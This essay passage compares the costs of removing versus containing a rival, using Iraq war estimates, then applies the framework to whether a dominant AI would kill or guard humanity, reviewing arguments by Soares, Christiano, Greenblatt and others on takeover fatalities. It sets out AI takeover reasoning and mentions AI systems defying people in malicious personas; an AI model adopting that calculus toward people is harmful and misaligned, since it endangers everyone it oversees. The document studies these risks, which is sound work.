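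If peace costs more than war, outsiders who prevent a war by making it more expensive may leave both sides worse off. Whether they do depends on the true costs, but governments decide whether to fight based on their estimates of those costs.

### What a settlement needs

Coe accepts that the two sides could always do better than war or an expensive peace if they could trust each other to stop the expensive measures. In the two-state example, a treaty that abolished arms would give each state 50 a year immediately, which is better than war at any discount rate. A weaker treaty might be enough, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent, peace is better than war once arms cost each side less than about 7 a year.

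The same is true of removal. With s at 0.8 and a at 0.1, the attempt in the running example has an expected cost of 275. Suppose the rival offers to disarm partly and admit inspectors, which would cut the yearly chance of the loss to one in 10,000 and the cost of monitoring to 0.1 a year. C would then fall to about 182, which is less than 275, so the decision-maker should accept. The rival should also prefer this deal to an 80 per cent chance of being removed.

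Disarming also makes the rival easier to attack. If s rose to 0.95 and a fell to zero after the deal, the decision-maker would lose 100 by making a new attempt and save 0.95 × 182, or about 173, and so would want to break the agreement. A rival who foresaw this would refuse to sign. Libya's government gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow that government. Such a deal depends on the stronger side's promise not to take advantage as much as on the weaker side's promise to stay weak. Bargaining theorists usually worry about the second promise, but the first may be harder to enforce.

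A third writer on Duck of Minerva argues that inspections can make the weaker side's promise more believable. They make it harder to build weapons in secret, so a state that admits inspectors has less to gain by cheating. The writer also argues that Iraq took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the 2003 war and that the American government ignored them. If so, a settlement was available, and the theory of commitment problems doesn't explain why the war happened.

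David Lake assesses these explanations in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* and thinks Iraq's inability to make a credible promise did matter. But he added on Duck of Minerva that Saddam Hussein was addressing several audiences at once, and that the Bush administration had skewed beliefs and failed to consider the likely cost of governing Iraq afterwards.

### The estimates for Iraq

Shortly before the invasion of March 2003, Davis, Murphy and Topel circulated an essay that they later revised as *War in Iraq versus Containment* (2006). According to the original figures, which Hess (2003) reports in *Guns and Butter?*, containing Iraq would cost the United States about $19 billion a year, with a present value of $380 billion. A war would cost about $125 billion, roughly a third of that present value.

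The $380 billion is $19 billion divided by 5 per cent, which is the sum of a 2 per cent interest rate and a 3 per cent yearly chance that the regime would turn peaceful by itself. Both rates are from the 2006 version. The calculation resembles the formula for C, but the 3 per cent is the chance of a good ending instead of a failure. It works like extra discounting, because nobody would need to pay for containment once the regime had changed. The calculation left out pL on the assumption that containment would always succeed.

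By 2006 the comparison looked very different. All figures are present values in billions of dollars.

| Estimate | War | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 essay | 125 | 380 |
| 2006, range of views before the invasion | 100–870 | 297 |
| 2006, the likely course of the war as of that January | 410–630 | 350–700, allowing for failures |

The containment figure of $297 billion assumes that roughly 28,000 troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft cost $14.5 billion a year. Davis and colleagues averaged the results of two costing methods, $11.3 billion and $17.8 billion. Some of these forces might have stayed in the region anyway, and cutting the annual cost by a third to allow for this lowers the total to $198 billion. The total depends as much on the assumed chance of peaceful change, which is 3 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, containment costs $212 billion, and at 2 per cent it costs $371 billion.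 Davis and colleagues knew of no statistical study of how likely such change is, so they based the 3 per cent on how long regimes such as those of North Korea and the Soviet Union had lasted.

The range of $350 billion to $700 billion also includes the costs of what might go wrong under containment: expensive military threats to make Iraq admit inspectors, limited wars, terrorist attacks, and a full war later on. The risk of a later war could by itself make containment the more expensive policy. A 25 per cent chance of one within ten years is enough if it would cost twice as much as an immediate war, and an 8 per cent chance is enough if it would cost five times as much. Davis and colleagues admit that there is no sure way to estimate either the chance of a later war or its relative cost, and they think this explains why people disagreed so sharply about the war.

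They also consider the possibility that a hostile Iraq would raise the yearly chance of a major terrorist attack by four percentage points. If an attack cost $100 billion, this would add $4 billion a year to the expected cost of containment, or $80 billion in present value. Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), a blog post, praised the paper as serious work but strongly doubted the four-point increase. The war might equally have raised the chance of an attack, in which case the $80 billion would be a cost of the war instead. Investigators found no large stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in Iraq after the invasion. This doesn't affect the $297 billion estimate, but it weakens the case for the higher ones, which depend on how dangerous Iraq would have become.

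Other economists put the cost of the war much higher. In *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War*, Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006) concluded that it would exceed $1 trillion and might exceed $2 trillion, compared with the government's original estimate of $50–60 billion. Their totals include effects on the wider economy, such as higher oil prices, which the containment estimates leave out. The government's own spending, excluding interest on the debt, comes to about $650 billion in one of their scenarios and $880 billion in the other. These figures are a fairer comparison and are still more than double the basic cost of containment. In *Estimating the Costs of War*, Stiglitz and Bilmes cite their later total of more than $3 trillion for Iraq and Afghanistan together. They also report that Davis said in 2008 he had underestimated the cost, because the United States had kept well over 100,000 troops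 in the region for five years.

The 2003 conclusion in favour of war would have held even if the war had cost about three times the original estimate. By January 2006, Davis and colleagues calculated that the likely cost was between 3.3 and five times that estimate. The basic estimate for the cost of containment had meanwhile fallen by about a fifth. In 2003 there were twelve years of containment to measure, but no record of occupying Iraq.

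Forecasters predicted the cost of invading Iraq much better than the cost of occupying it. In the 2006 scenarios, sending the army, defeating Iraq's forces and bringing the invasion force home cost between $45 billion and $63 billion, close to what the government had predicted for the whole war. The occupation cost between $35 billion and $410 billion. An estimate of K for removing a rival therefore needs to include the cost of whatever must replace the rival. The Pentagon made a related mistake in Vietnam, where it assumed the war would end by June 1967 and underestimated the total cost by around 90 per cent.

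William Nordhaus gave a better estimate before the invasion, a range from $99 billion for a short and favourable war to just under $2 trillion for a long and unfavourable one. The range is too wide to settle the choice, but it shows that the case for war depended on the war going well. If Nordhaus's two cases were the only possibilities, even a 15 per cent chance of the bad one would have raised the expected cost to about $380 billion, the 2003 estimate for containment.

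Removing a rival can also create new rivals. Stiglitz and Bilmes point out that most of the fighters in Iraq were volunteers, so the way the Americans fought affected how many there were. At some stages, killing or imprisoning one insurgent probably increased the size of the opposition. They also warn that driving an organisation out of one country achieves little if it can set up in another. In both cases s is lower than it seems when the regime falls.

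### Harming people for what they might do

People, unlike bombs, have a claim not to be harmed, and many philosophers hold that they don't lose it merely because they might do something terrible later. The just-war theorist Michael Walzer, for example, allows a state to strike first against an enemy that clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He does not allow a state to go to war only to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

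The condition for attempting removal doesn't reflect this distinction. K and L include only the decision-maker's losses, not harm to the rival or to the people living near it. The consequentialist, who judges actions by their results for everyone, replies that the calculation should include everyone's losses. Leaving a danger in place also harms people, and they have claims too.

Davis and colleagues, making this kind of argument about Iraqi lives, estimated that the regime and its policies were causing 10,000 to 30,000 early deaths a year under containment. Over the regime's expected remaining life, with future deaths discounted at 2 per cent a year, that came to between 200,000 and 600,000. Pre-war forecasts of Iraqi deaths in an invasion were lower, at up to 50,000 soldiers and a similar number of civilians. They concluded that containment would probably kill more Iraqis, but warned that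 a long civil war could change that conclusion.

Both sides of that comparison now look doubtful. Severe fighting between Sunnis and Shiites followed in 2006. More than half of the deaths blamed on the containment years were of young children under sanctions. But in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reported that surveys taken after the invasion showed no large rise in child deaths under sanctions, and that the Iraqi government had manipulated an influential 1999 survey.

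The moral objection to removing a rival would remain even with better estimates. Suppose removal would certainly kill 1,000 innocent people. If left alone, the rival has a 10 per cent chance of eventually killing 100,000, so the expected number of deaths under containment is 10,000. If only expected deaths matter, removal is better by ten to one. The objector replies that in nine cases out of ten the 1,000 would die to prevent something that was never going to happen, and that killing them is worse than failing to prevent deaths that someone else might cause.

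The consequentialist should hesitate here too, because the simple count leaves out provocation. With s at 0.8 and a at 0.1, the attempt kills 1,000 people, has a 10 per cent chance of provoking the deaths of 100,000, and has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the danger as it was. The expected toll is 1,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 12,000, which is worse than containment. A general permission to strike on estimates like these would also give every state more reason to fear its neighbours, which would make attacks more likely. For these reasons a consequentialist can support a strict rule against preventive attacks.

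Some people reject preventive war because it harms people for what others might do, but containment can also do this. Sanctions fall on a whole population to restrain its rulers, and most of those who suffer have no say in what the rulers decide. Someone who makes this objection therefore can't accept every form of containment merely because it involves no invasion.

The two views still lead to different choices when an attempt is very unlikely to provoke anything. If a were 0.01 and s were 0.95, removal in the example would have an expected toll of about 2,400, compared with 10,000 for containment. A consequentialist who trusted those figures would have a strong reason to attack. The objector would still refuse to kill the 1,000, at least until the rival began preparing to strike.

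## Whether a dominant AI would remove or contain humanity

Writers on AI have debated whether a dominant AI would remove or contain people as a source of risk. Suppose an AI has gained decisive power over the world and does not care whether people live or die. Removal then means killing everyone, and containment means letting people live under guard.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares expects a dominant AI to kill everyone. Living things contain energy and materials that it could use. The Sun holds far more, but the AI could take both. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze anyway.

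Soares also thinks people would be a risk to the AI because, having just built one superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best human minds), they could build another. The second might threaten the first even if people alone could not. He adds in a footnote that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to keep them from ever building a rival, especially since they would try to defeat the monitoring.

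This argument amounts to the claim that K is less than C, and it doesn't depend on variance or the appeal of certainty. Any agent that wants to keep its losses low would act on that claim if figures supported it, but Soares gives none.

### The price of leaving people alive

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave estimates in the first long reply to the post. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and still have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people. He accepted that killing people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that does not apply to an AI with decisive power.

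Let everything the AI could ever achieve be worth 1. To be generous to Soares, we can take Christiano's figures at their upper limits and treat serious trouble as the loss of everything. Containment then loses the AI a trillionth of this value to guards and a billionth to risk, or 1.001 billionths in total. Killing everyone avoids this loss and gains up to another billionth in resources. Even if the killing loses the AI nothing, it gains at most about two billionths of the total, the same share as 0.4 pence out of lifetime earnings of £2 million.

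An AI that valued people's survival at three billionths of the total would therefore guard them, while one that valued their deaths at the same amount would kill them even if they posed no risk. Christiano concluded that the debate should be about small preferences of this kind. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist.

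Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no such preference. His conclusion can still hold for that AI under Christiano's figures, because even a difference of two billionths determines the choice if the options are otherwise equal. But a preference worth three billionths would reverse the conclusion, so we can infer little from it about an AI whose preferences we don't know exactly.

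Even an indifferent AI could have practical reasons to keep people alive. Another participant in the thread mentioned trade, science and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI will meet beings who would take a thousandth of its resources because it had killed everyone. Its expected loss from killing everyone would be a billionth of its resources, about the same as its expected loss from the risk people pose. The AI might not need living people to protect itself, though. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save records of human brains and sell them to aliens. The records would preserve some of the option value, as sequencing does for the smallpox virus.

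### Whether a little concern is likely

In a question session for the podcast Bankless, reproduced in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only a very tiny bit to spare them. But he thought getting it to care a tiny bit was the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compared this to having a computer run Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

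The comparison works best if caring about people requires a full account of what is good for them, but a preference for leaving existing creatures alone may be much simpler. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI with messy values, loosely based on human culture, might respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not try to create people, but it would have a reason not to destroy those who already exist.

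Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something similar to people, but he expects it to replace people with a version it likes better. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Not in the way that matters." An AI that acts kindly 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent kind. Christiano, however, suspects that most minds have rather incoherent preferences, and knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that could make us confident that an AI wouldn't care at all. His calculation shows how little concern would be enough, but not that the concern would be for actual people instead of a substitute.

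Decision theory cannot settle this disagreement, because it takes an agent's values as given. The disagreement depends on assumptions about the AI's motives, such as that it is indifferent to people, that it cares about them slightly, or that it always wants more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended a version of the last assumption by arguing that some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of this idea to argue that AIs will seek power. Even if power helps with nearly every goal, an AI that already has nearly all of it might not care about gaining another billionth.

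### How long the guards would have to hold

Christiano didn't say what period his one-in-a-billion chance covered. Two readers had already argued about how long humans could be kept under guard, in the comments on Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), a post about how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. One reader thought ruling AIs could easily assign each person many small, superintelligent police drones and build controls into all computers and robots. People could then live in great wealth without being able to make anything dangerous, and the AIs would use only a tiny portion of the solar system's resources.

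The other reader doubted that this would work for 10³⁶ years, roughly how long life could last in the universe. In that time, someone as gifted as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan might work out the basics of AI without a computer, share them, and find a hidden place to run one. The table shows how much the length of the period matters. The last two rows assume a constant hazard.

| What "one in a billion" covers | Chance of failure in 5 billion years | Chance of failure in 10³⁶ years |
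|---|---|---|
| All time | At most one in a billion | One in a billion |
| Each century | About 5% | Practically certain |
| Each year | Over 99% | Practically certain |

Christiano probably meant the chance over all time, since he weighed it against a share of the civilisation's total resources. The yearly chances of containment failing would then have to add up to no more than a billionth. If the chance were constant for 10³⁶ years, it would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁵ a year. Nobody could have good evidence for such a figure, which is far below the one-in-100,000 limit in British nuclear guidance.

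A falling hazard makes the task much easier. If it fell by 2 per cent a year, a first-year risk of one in 50 billion would be low enough. The AI could lower the hazard by improving its guards and limiting what people could learn and build. The loss L might shrink too, because once the AI had spread to other stars, a rival on Earth might no longer be able to destroy everything. The Ramanujan example gives reason to doubt that the hazard would keep falling towards zero, since every generation would include new people with new ideas. This part of the dispute is about what guards can do, not what the AI wants.

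The guards would not have to last for 10³⁶ years if the AI could still kill everyone later. It could decide every year whether keeping people alive was worth the resources and risk. This would protect it against dangers it could see growing, but not against a rival that people had already finished building in secret.

The reader who doubted the guards thought it was enough to show that the AI would lose notably more from the threat than from killing everyone. That is the right test for an AI with no other reason to keep people alive. For any other AI, the loss from the threat must also exceed the value it places on keeping them alive.

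### An agent that is never certain

Bostrom has described a kind of agent that would seem to have a reason to act on any risk, however small. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, an AI whose only goal was to make ten paperclips would never have a reason to stop. Once it had apparently made them, it would still gain more from checking than from doing nothing, because it could always have miscounted or have a false memory of making them.

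Suppose success is worth 1 to this AI, failure is worth 0, and it is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded. Another check that makes it 99.99 per cent sure is worth 0.0009. Each further tenfold cut in doubt is worth a tenth as much as the last, but always more than zero. Since the AI has no other goal, it loses nothing it values by using materials and energy for checks. People who might interfere with the paperclips are another source of doubt, so it seems the AI should remove them, even if the chance of interference is one in a trillion.

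This is the case of free removal again, with the same limit. If trying to kill everyone were more likely to destroy the paperclips by accident than people were to interfere with them, the AI should leave people alone and find a safer way to reduce its doubt. Bostrom's point shows that such an AI would keep acting, but not that it would kill people.

Deadlines could also limit the checking. If the goal is to make ten paperclips by midnight, nothing the AI does tomorrow can affect whether it succeeds. If it has to make ten every year, turning the Earth into equipment for recounting this year's paperclips could endanger next year's. Telling it to make them "as soon as possible" would not set a deadline, because the AI could make them quickly and then spend forever confirming that it had.

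### Agents that stop at good enough

Another possible solution is an agent that stops when an outcome is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* and argued that people decide this way instead of looking for the best option. Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), describes a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips. Once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, it has met its target and doesn't need to reduce the remaining doubt.

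Armstrong argues that a satisficer, which seeks only to reach a target level of expected utility, may be as dangerous as a *maximiser*, which always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target. In a commenter's example, Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine and, if she refuses them, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5 on average. As a maximiser she would hold out for the ten and could expect nine on average, which meets her target.

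Other commenters noted that an agent that chose a plan for the whole game could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. They also pointed out that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. For example, if a dominant AI's target is a 90 per cent chance of success and guarding people leaves a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the AI has already met its target and doesn't need to rewrite itself.

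But killing people would meet the target too, and satisficing doesn't specify which of two acceptable options to take. A planner using a chance constraint takes the one that uses the fewest resources. An AI that did the same would kill everyone if that took fewer resources than guarding them, which is the comparison Soares made. An AI that preferred whichever option changed the world least would leave people alone. Satisficing can therefore remove one reason for killing people, but their safety depends on how the AI breaks ties. The AI might also build a maximiser to do its work and leave it running.

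Some commenters preferred to define a satisficer as an agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips. Armstrong's version would accept an absurd gamble, such as a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, while the capped version would much rather have nine for certain. But the capped agent is still a maximiser, and it can never be certain that it has nine paperclips, so it still faces Bostrom's problem of unending doubt.

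### Estimates of how many would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if AIs with aims their developers never intended took over, about half of all people would die on average, and that there was about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He called the subject very speculative. The average covers some outcomes in which everyone dies and others in which few do, and it includes deaths during the takeover itself.

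The largest part of the extinction estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and require well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. For example, the AIs might keep people in a shelter while they boiled the oceans. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because other powerful beings would reward them for it.

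Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss, or they might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. They might also never act on the motive, as human organisations usually neglect very small priorities unrelated to their main work. Multiplying the 85 per cent chance that a slight motive exists by the 80 per cent chance that it is enough gives roughly 70 per cent for both.

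The result depends heavily on the assumed 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least slight concern for humans. One reader put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that estimate, the 70 per cent falls to about 10 per cent, and industrial growth would probably kill nearly everyone unless the AIs didn't want to grow quickly.

Soares's argument about rivals has little effect on these estimates. Greenblatt recognizes that AIs without total dominance might kill people to stay in power, but counts this only among the deaths from the takeover itself, which add about five percentage points to the chance of extinction. The possibility that AIs would want to kill or drastically alter people adds about four.

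A critic replied in 2026 that outcomes would split between few deaths and extinction. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, power grids and armies can also keep deaths low for a long time and then fail together. The critic compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around 35 or 50 per cent. On this view, about 89 per cent of people would die on average after a takeover.

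The argument about resistance is strong while the outcome of a conflict is in doubt, but weaker once an AI has decisive power, because people can then do little to threaten it. The comparison with airliners also seems weaker at that point. Nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash, but an AI that kept people in shelters could choose how many places to build, so an outcome in which only some people survive wouldn't require much luck.

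The critic's last argument is a problem for all of these calculations. The critic observed that when present AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself. Soares and Christiano both assume an AI that can compare billionths and act on the result. This is an assumption about how the AI thinks, separate from any about what it wants.

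### Keeping people for what they produce

An AI that cares nothing for people might still want what they produce. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models such an AI, which wants zinc to make paperclips. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of their zinc so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, the AI may still do better by taxing them than by taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more.

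Suppose robbing people brings the AI 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while taxing them brings 30 every year. Taxing is better if the AI discounts future income at less than about 29 per cent a year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares very little about the future.

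Thompson then considers an AI that will have only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI is patient enough to wait for delivery, it does best to pay them for zinc they haven't yet made. In the model they then deliver it, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had.

The model leaves out the choice between removal and containment because the AI can only trade with people, tax them, steal from them or ignore them. Suppose it could also kill them and use their land and energy to run machines that produced 50 a year. Ignoring the cost of switching, taxing people for 30 would then be worse at any discount rate. Thompson answers that the AI would do better to leave mundane work to people, because its own computing power would have more valuable uses. But the AI could build simpler machines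 for that work, and people also need land and energy. Soares makes a similar point about horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing people own, and suggests that people might bribe it to limit the harm it does to them. It is hard to see what they could offer, because a bribe has to be something the AI wants and couldn't simply take.

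The risk of a rival changes the effect of patience. Suppose the AI's future is worth 1 a year forever, so its present value is 1/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. If people have a constant chance λ each year of destroying that future, the expected loss is λ/ρ a year, which is larger for a more patient AI because its ρ is lower. If killing people would take no resources, the AI gains from keeping them alive only if they produce more than λ/ρ each year, after subtracting the resources used to guard them.

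With λ at 10⁻¹⁵ and a discount rate of one in a million per year, people have to produce more than a billionth of the AI's yearly gain for the AI to be better off sparing them. If the AI is a thousand times more patient, they have to produce more than a millionth. A more patient AI is therefore more likely to kill people who might one day build a rival, although it is less likely to rob people who are useful.
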